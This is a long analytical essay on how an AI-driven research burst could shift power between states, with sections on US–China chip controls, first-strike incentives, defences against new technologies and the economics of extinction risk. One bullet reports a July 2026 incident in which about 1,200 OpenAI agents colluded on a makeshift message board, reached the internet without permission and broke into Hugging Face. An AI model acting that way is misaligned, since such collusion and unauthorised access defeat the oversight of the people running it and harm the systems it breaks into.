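If AI speeds up its own development, the gap widens instead. Under Chan and colleagues' central figures, four months of research at the start makes software about 1.8 times as good. Seventeen months in, the leader is moving at ten times today's pace, and its software is about 18 times as good as that of a follower four months behind. That gap equals about 19 months of progress at today's pace. Four full months at the tenfold pace would produce 40 months of progress, but the leader reaches that pace only at the end of the four months.

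In both cases the follower reaches the leader's current position four months from now. A lead therefore changes the balance of power only if the leader can use those months to do something the follower cannot reverse, or to extend the lead.

Putting a new technology to use usually takes longer than four months, because a country has to manufacture it, train people to use it and reorganise its forces or firms around it. Britain put the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck into service in 1918, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies used carriers far better. Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains such reversals by what innovations demand of their adopters. Some mainly cost money, but others require an armed force to change how it fights and promotes people, which established powers often resist.

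### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The American lead in nuclear weapons rested mostly on production. More than four fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget of about $2 billion paid for the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made enriched uranium and plutonium, while Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, received about 4%. Physicists in several countries knew by 1939 that a bomb might be possible, but only the United States built the plants during the war.

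Production also limited how useful the American atomic monopoly was. By official American figures, the United States had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In April 1947 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that none of the bombs was assembled. In 1948 the air force had only about thirty bombers that could carry one. A military committee concluded in May 1949 that the planned atomic attack on Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

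American diplomats gained little from their country's atomic monopoly. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but none could carry an atomic bomb, and an airlift broke the blockade. Stalin also rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, which would have opened Soviet territory to inspection before the United States gave up its bombs. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the bomb made Stalin less willing to compromise, because he took care not to seem intimidated.

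In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined later cases and concluded that nuclear states are no better than other states at forcing concessions. The American nuclear monopoly may still have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe, but this is hard to confirm because no attack happened.

The American nuclear monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on the design in 1945. Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Even with the design, the Soviet Union needed four years, largely because it had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium.

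Some American officials badly overestimated how long the US lead in atomic weapons would last. Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant warned in 1944 that another capable country could catch up in three or four years, and the Soviet Union did so in about four. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected it to take up to twenty. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

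A thief who copies a trained AI model needs only enough chips to run it, whereas a stolen bomb design was useless without industrial plants. But a leading country can also put software to use much sooner than it could build bombers. Chan and colleagues single out cyberspace as a place where a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. A country that led in designing missiles or submarines would still have to wait for factories and shipyards to build them, as the atomic leader did.

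### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, examines whether the leading country could gain enough of a lead to dominate the world completely just by growing its economy faster, without needing weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought describes its conclusions as tentative.

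When countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Forethought argues that AI able to do all mental and physical work would break this pattern, because an economy could then invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output. In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its own size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − c · Y₀ · t)

If each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, the larger economy's lead widens. For example, a country with an output of 30 that initially grows 6% a year starts 1.5 times as large as one with an output of 20 that initially grows 4%. It is 2.25 times as large after ten years and six times as large after fifteen.

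Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it grew alone, the rest of the world could trade among itself and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to pull away from everyone else. The United States and its allies already have that much.

Forethought thinks the United States could produce more than half of world output by itself. It reasons that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The comparison is weak because, on Angus Maddison's widely used estimates, Britain's share took more than three centuries to rise eightfold, from about 1% in 1500 to 9% in 1870, and it never came near half.

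A leader that cut off trade would also lose supplies it cannot make itself, above all the machines and materials for advanced chips. Forethought supposes that this might cut everyone's output to a third for a while. If output were doubling every year, the leader would recover in under two years. It might even get what it wanted from trading partners by threatening to cut off trade.

The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that followers can copy the leader's technology. American AI would be most valuable where it could direct workers and machines, and most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. If several American companies compete to sell AI services, for example, superintelligent systems would end up teaching German workers to build advanced robots in Germany, and German firms would keep much of the gain. To prevent this, the American government would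 have to stop its companies from making their best sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run and turn away other democracies. Forethought concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It considers an American-led bloc that shuts out authoritarian countries the most likely way for that to happen.

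A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar power in space would stay ahead even after others had copied its technology. Forethought says it is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

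The equation assumes that growth keeps accelerating across a whole economy, which most economists doubt. With strong bottlenecks, the leader's growth might rise to 4% or 5% a year while others stayed at 2%. A country with 25% of world output that grew three percentage points faster than the rest would take about 37 years to reach half, and its rivals would have that time to copy it.

### Ding's case for diffusion

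Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters much even for economic leadership. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country overtakes others by spreading a general purpose technology across more industries than its rivals do, which depends on how many ordinary engineers it trains. The usual account is that a country gets ahead by inventing and dominating a few new industries and collecting the profits.

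Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, the most scientific new industry, and by 1913 its firms made more than four fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States still became the richest large economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, and the colleges that trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding says this was because American companies adopted computers in many more industries and had far more software engineers to help them.

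The worked example of delayed use shows how a country that gets discoveries first could still fall behind in a burst. Suppose one country gets every discovery first but needs 15 years to put the slow half of them to use, while another gets everything four months later but needs only ten. After twenty years, the technology in use in the second country is about 8% ahead.

Three cases are a small sample, and the winners differed from the losers in many ways besides engineering education. It is also unclear whether AI would need the same slow spread of skills. Electrifying a factory in 1900 took human engineers, but an AI system that can work as an engineer might do part of the job of installing AI. Ding's mechanism would then matter less overall, but it would still matter most where machines, approvals and customers' trust limit how fast the technology spreads, as they did for electric motors.

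Ding's evidence also concerns decades of economic growth, while Chan and colleagues worry about what a state could do with months of superiority in one military field, so the two arguments can both be true. *Engines of Power* (2023), by Ding and Allan Dafoe, brings them closer by examining how electricity changed warfare. Electricity's military effects were broad and slow, and they favoured countries whose civilian industry had already adopted it.

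### What closes gaps and what keeps them open

Followers learn a great deal from what leaders publish and sell. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model in early 2025 partly by copying and improving on American training methods. Forethought adds that a single graph of performance against computing power, from OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model, o1, made similar systems much easier to build. When a company sells access to a model, others can train their own models on its answers. Buyers can also learn from physical products, for example by taking a robot apart.

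Open models close the gap between countries most directly, because anyone with enough chips can run them. Stealing closed models would have the same effect. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal the file that contains a trained model, and judged that no company could yet stop a determined attempt by the most capable states. If that is still true, a research lead may last only until a rival's intelligence service learns of it.

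Secrecy protects a lead but can limit revenue. A company can keep its research methods to itself, as Anthropic has done, but it can't earn much from a model without selling access to it.

Chips are the strongest barrier to catching up, because a follower can copy an algorithm much faster than it can build a chip factory. They matter more when AI does the research, because a country with five times as many chips as a rival and equally good software has five times the research effort. If research speed rises with the square root of effort (a λ of 0.5), that country advances about 2.2 times as fast.

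American policy is to keep that advantage. The most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence in November 2026 was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department moved against Chinese firms that rent American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Congress planned to go further in the annual defence bill by tracking licensed chips and setting joint controls with allies on chipmaking equipment, according to a South China Morning Post report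 relayed by UA.News.

The controls give China a strong reason to replace American chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were building their own supply, which he thought was "probably many years behind". He is defending his government's policy, so he may be overstating China's lag. President Trump suggested that China might buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. If chips keep improving, such a policy would allow trade while keeping the chips China can buy a set number of years behind the best American ones, and a burst would make each of those years matter more.

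### The incentive to strike first

A government that expects a rival to pull ahead permanently has a reason to act before that happens. James Fearon described the logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two rivals contest something worth 100 to each. If they fought today, each would expect to win half and lose 15 to damage, for a net of 35. If one expects its share to fall to 20 after the other's research burst, it does better to fight now. The rival pulling ahead would be willing to promise it 40 to avoid war, but nothing would force that rival to keep the promise after the burst. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

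Doubt about the burst weakens the incentive to fight. If the weaker side thinks there is a 50% chance that its share will fall, waiting is worth 35, the same as fighting. But a country would lose less through sabotage than through war. If a saboteur lost 5 by wrecking a data centre and this restored the old balance, the attack would be worthwhile once the chance of a burst passed one in six. A government could therefore be tempted to commit sabotage on quite weak evidence.

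*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, builds a policy on this temptation. It argues that states will not let a rival win sole control of superintelligence and have ways to stop it, from spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centres. If every state knows this, the paper argues, none will try for sole control. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that governments state in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities and allow some inspection. It also recommends tighter control of chips and models to keep them from terrorists.

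Critics point out an important flaw in the nuclear comparison. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, but a state that wants to stop a burst has to attack first, before it can be sure there is one. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), doubt that sabotage would work reliably and warn that strikes on data centres could escalate. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that outsiders might miss a breakthrough in algorithms, which needs no new buildings, or mistake ordinary growth for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that a threat can restrain a rival without perfect intelligence or exact red lines.

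The historical evidence for sabotage is mixed. American officials discussed a preventive war against the Soviet Union while the United States had an atomic monopoly, and a strike on China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but presidents decided against both. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that the attack pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme. An attack on a data centre could likewise push AI research into secrecy, making it harder for rivals to monitor.

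Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, also of RAND, discuss this danger in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). The five problems are sudden "wonder weapons", broad shifts in national power, non-experts who could make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability as countries race. They stress that a policy aimed at one problem can worsen another. For example, a crash programme to get a wonder weapon first gives rivals more reason to strike.

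Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that a burst would make a first strike less useful to both sides if it came in a field where AI improves defence more than attack, such as finding and fixing software flaws.

### National programmes for AI in science

The United States and China have both set up programmes to bring about a burst of research. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which is meant to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of the 17 national laboratories with AI models and robotic laboratories. The order compared the effort to the Manhattan Project and gave the department 270 days to show the system working on at least one scientific problem. The department aims to double the productivity of American research and engineering within ten years.

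Doubling research efficiency over the decade would be a large achievement, but the burst would be small. If all research rose smoothly to twice its efficiency, technology in the worked example would end up about 4% above its normal path. The funding is also small compared with that of the project it is likened to. In December 2025 the department announced investments of about $320 million, roughly 0.03% of what the United States spends on R&D in a year. Most of the value would have to come from computers, data and staff that the laboratories already have, and from AI companies that pay for their own models.

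China's plan puts more weight on use. The State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. Science comes first among the policy's six areas, with plans to build scientific models, open up research data and upgrade major facilities with AI. The policy also aims for use of devices and software agents that run on the new AI to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The government has not explained precisely how it will measure use, and officials who must meet a target often report meeting it even when they have not.

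If Ding is right, those adoption targets matter more than either country's science programme. In an earlier paper he found that China scored much higher on indicators of innovation than on indicators of how widely firms use new technology, so the targets address a real weakness.

### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States began formal talks on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the talks, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported. Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both sides announced that they would continue discussing AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official statements,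 which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name, wherever China writes "AI".

On 10 November Bessent said he hoped and expected that the US and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the competition to continue, and the new chip rule followed six days later.

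Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the meeting. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military systems. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, notes that Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands. The agreement Bessent described covers far more operations, but neither government has said whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole,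 or how one side could check that the other was complying.

None of these agreements deals with the commitment problem. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI system for an attack, but it would not show how quickly the other side is automating AI research, which a government that fears a rival's burst would most want to know. Chan and colleagues propose that countries agree to report early-warning signs, fund research on how to verify an agreement, and run war games of an intelligence explosion. Verification would be hard because it means looking inside the companies and laboratories whose work both governments most want to keep secret.

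A joint slowdown looks unlikely for now. At a forum in Hong Kong, Chinese government advisers rejected calls for a more cautious pace that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had published on 30 November, according to the Turkish site DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, head of a state-backed AI strategy institute, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Both favoured working with the United States on safety. The two governments had scheduled a second round of the dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

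## Dangerous technologies, defences and the time to adapt

A faster flow of discoveries will include dangerous ones, such as methods for making new pathogens or breaking into computer systems. The harm they do depends as much on whether defences arrive first as on how many there are.

### Why the order of arrival matters

Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject each dose of a vaccine. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so designing it instantly would have saved only those few days. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of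 any COVID vaccine.

Suppose a new biological threat appears every ten years, and a vaccine takes a year to design and another year to make and distribute. People are then unprotected for 24 months in every 120, or 20% of the time. Now suppose a burst makes threats appear ten times as often and vaccine design ten times as fast, but manufacture and distribution still take a year. Each threat now leaves people unprotected for 13.2 months, and a new one arrives every 12, so they are never fully protected.

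If every step sped up tenfold, each threat would last 2.4 months and people would still be unprotected 20% of the time. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in this way in cyber security, because both are mostly digital, but that organisations' procedures can still slow defenders. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, two months after Microsoft released the update that would have stopped it.

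A burst can also reverse the order in which a threat and its defence arrive. Suppose that at the old pace, builders would have fitted good air filters in most buildings by 2050, and cheap tools for designing pathogens would have appeared in 2060. If a burst brings the tools forward to 2032 but builders work no faster, people face 18 years of danger they would otherwise have avoided. In a more immediate example from Chan and colleagues, AI models that can help design pathogens could come out before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse.

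The bottlenecks that delay the benefits of a burst give little protection against its dangers. A new drug takes about ten years to pass its trials, but an attacker doesn't need approval. Attackers still need materials, laboratory skill and tests of their designs, so AI should speed up attacks less than it speeds up designing them.

### Decisions that cannot wait for better AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The first atomic test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. People would think no faster, so it would be as if they were awake for only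 an hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list the "grand challenges" that such a decade could bring:

- AI systems could escape human control. Chan and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.
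- New weapons could include engineered pathogens, far larger nuclear arsenals and insect-sized drones. One drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar.
- A ruler with an automated army and police force would no longer need the loyalty of soldiers and officials, and could keep power indefinitely.
- Governments would have to decide who may claim resources in space, and whether AI systems that might be conscious have rights.
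- AI could persuade people of falsehoods, or make them so suspicious that they ignore good advice.

Many of these problems would become serious only once AI was far more capable than people, so it might make sense to work on keeping AI under control and leave the rest to better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. They see little use in searching for drug candidates by hand if AI will soon do it much better, and they expect nanotechnology to come too late to be worth much preparation now.

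They argue that other problems cannot wait. Someone could use moderately capable AI to seize a government before there was better AI to prevent it, and would then control the better AI too. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials and company heads stay in their posts for years. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but the winner would have no reason to offer that deal afterwards.

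The bargaining argument is the weakest, because nothing would force the winner to keep its promise. The argument about slow institutions is stronger, since it holds even if the burst is modest. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that nobody in 1925 could have foreseen most of the century's challenges, so they mainly recommend preparations that would help with many problems. For example, governments could let civil servants use the best AI models, and agree in advance on an event that would trigger emergency plans, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers.

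### How much risk faster growth is worth

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what risk of human extinction would be worth taking for much faster growth. In his simplest model, people should keep using a dangerous AI system as long as:

growth rate > yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life

Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or about six times the $40,000 they consume in a year. If AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the gain is 10% of a year's consumption and the expected loss is 6%, so using it is worthwhile. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is 12%, and people should never start using it. Jones made up both risks to show how sensitive the answer is to them.

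As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. How quickly depends on γ, the parameter from the interest-rate rule that measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Under Jones's rule, if γ is 1, people should run the 1% annual risk for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

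In a second model, Jones assumes a one-time risk when people adopt AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. Its "longer life" columns assume that AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
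| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption is worth so little at a γ of 2 because well-being has a ceiling. In Jones's units, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today, so it is 6 now and cannot exceed 7. A jump from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. The figure halves to 7.1% because consumption would grow 2% a year even without AI, which gives people part of the gain.

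Extra years of life have no such ceiling, so the acceptable risk rises to nearly 30% if AI halves the death rate, even when γ is high.

The calculation assumes that the medical gains can't be had without the danger. If less dangerous AI could achieve half of the fall in the death rate, with growth staying at 2%, the risk worth taking for the remaining gains would be about 18% by Jones's formula with γ at 2, down from 29% for all of them.

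Jones's method treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would consider extinction far worse, because it also prevents all future generations. When he gives the future more weight, the extinction risk worth accepting in return for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at a γ of 2. But if AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because more people benefit in each later generation. Results this far apart make the model a poor guide to how much risk to accept, but they do show that the case for taking large risks depends much more on longer lives than on wealth.

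Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude in *The Economics of p(doom)* that people should rationally spend a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and in some cases should not develop transformative AI at all. They find that when γ is above 1, people tolerate very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

Jones also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends the model to include a pause. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he reported that some settings favour pausing first.

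### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

Jones assumes that life without AI carries no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assume that the world is already dangerous because of nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, runs an investment fund that bets on AI.

In their basic model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is, so faster growth means less time at each dangerous level. If a dangerous period lasts 50 years with a 0.2% risk each year, the total risk is about 10%. At twice the speed, the period lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 5%. Stopping growth is the worst choice in the long run, because a world that stays at a 0.1% yearly risk has an even chance of catastrophe within about 700 years.

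This works only if the danger eventually passes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that most people who expect it to pass have simply assumed so, as the philosopher David Thorstad had pointed out. Their own reason is that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk then rises and later falls, as pollution has in many countries. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is above 1.

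In one simulation, the yearly risk to survival is about 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years. The chance of long-run survival is about 65%, and jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points, even though the model's assumptions favour speed. Cutting the yearly risk by 2.6% throughout, for example from 0.1% to 0.0974% today, would raise the chance of survival by the same amount.

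The result also holds only if safety measures speed up along with everything else. In one of the paper's examples, the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks with the square of time, however fast technology advances. If technology grows with the square root of time, the total risk over all future years is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The air filters that arrive too late are a small-scale example of safety measures failing to keep up.

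The risk might also come from developing technologies rather than living with them, because any experiment could go badly wrong. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, faster research brings the same total risk sooner, but it raises the total if running many experiments at once makes each one more dangerous. A later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), acknowledges this.

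Suppose that at today's pace, getting through the dangerous period carries a 10% risk from living with dangerous technologies and a 1% risk from how fast they are developed. If going faster divides the 10% and multiplies the 1% by the same factor, the total risk is lowest, at 6.3%, when the pace is about three times today's. At ten times today's pace, the total is back to today's 11%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may well be high, but nobody has measured the risks that would determine it.

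A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thinks the case for speed fails if the peak in risk is high enough, as it might be with very capable AI. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk, so waiting is safer if ten years of safety research would lower the peak by more than that. Another forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, challenges the assumption that countries become more cautious as they get richer, because those that fear being conquered may spend on dangerous weapons however rich they are.

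### Defensive technologies first

Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make pathogens easier to engineer may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this differential technological development. People who disagree about the overall pace of research can still support it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiles of protective equipment, systems to spot new pathogens early, and far-ultraviolet lamps to disinfect the air in buildings. Such projects can be worthwhile even if they reduce risk only slightly. Spending 1% of American GDP on them would come to about $900 per person. If preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, the money is well spent as long as it cuts each person's chance of dying by about one in 11,000.

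Private companies have little reason to develop a defence against a threat that doesn't exist yet. Chan and colleagues suggest tax incentives, prizes and advance market commitments, in which governments promise to buy a product if someone develops it. In 2009 donors made a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Médecins Sans Frontières objected that much of the money went to Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline for vaccines they had already largely developed.

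It is also hard to tell which technologies are defensive. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country with perfect missile defence could launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation, so its rivals might strike before the system was ready. Better surveillance could catch terrorists planning to release a pathogen, but it could also help a dictator find dissidents.

Holding back dangerous research has drawbacks too. From 2014 to 2017 the American government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza and coronaviruses more dangerous. Some virologists objected that the pause also held up work useful for vaccines and for monitoring flu.

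### Trials, stockpiles and institutions

Much of the delay in responding to a new threat comes from work that people could do beforehand. Britain's RECOVERY trial began testing COVID treatments in many hospitals in March 2020. By June it had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Most other trials were too small or badly designed to give a clear answer. Bugin and Woodcock (2021), in *Trends in COVID-19 Therapeutic Clinical Trials*, found that only about 5% of the treatment groups they examined could have given one.

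The American government also paid companies to start making vaccines before trials had finished, accepting that some doses might go to waste. In the earlier example, if preparation cut the time for manufacture and distribution from 12 months to three, people would be unprotected 35% of the time instead of all the time.

Few people openly oppose such preparation, but it competes for money with more immediate needs. Masks and medicines expire, and an unused stockpile looks like waste. When COVID arrived, the American stockpile held about 1% of the masks officials thought a severe pandemic would require in a year. Hospitals have similar reasons not to pay staff for trials that may never happen.

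Institutions also take time to build. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI, as well as legal limits on how governments use AI. Emergency powers can be dangerous, because a government could use them against its opponents.

### Slowing the pace

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, who signed it, launched his own AI company four months later.

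The 2026 calls for a slowdown came from inside the leading companies. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to develop ways to "pace and constrain" the automation of AI research. Amodei and Altman made their own call in November, while Anthropic was still speeding up. A leading company also has less to lose from a slowdown if its rivals are held back too.

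Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require safety measures before a company continues, limit how much capabilities can rise in a given period, or prepare to pause particular research jobs in data centres. They warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one.

The other main drawback is delay. If AI would halve the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each year of delay would add 0.5 percentage points to the average person's chance of dying. By Jones's way of counting, a ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about five percentage points to be worthwhile. A smaller reduction would be enough if future generations count for more, or if trials would delay the new treatments anyway.

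Others think slowing down would be more dangerous than going faster. The newsletter article *AI acceleration* uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model to argue that going faster may be safer, and it stresses the danger of China developing superintelligence first. Chinese government advisers also rejected Amodei and Altman's call.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that regulation in one country could help countries that don't adopt it, so they think regulation would probably need international agreement. Alternatively, a leading country could build a large enough lead to slow down safely, but others would have to trust its promise to share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest starting the acceleration sooner, so that AI software has less room to improve quickly later. This would spread the change over more years but leave less time to prepare before it began.

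Preparation reduces how much slowing is needed. In the example of threats and vaccines, suppose people were unprotected 20% of the time before the burst, and a government wants to keep that share from rising. Threats can then arrive only 1.8 times as often as before if making and distributing a vaccine still takes a year, but 5.7 times as often if it takes three months.
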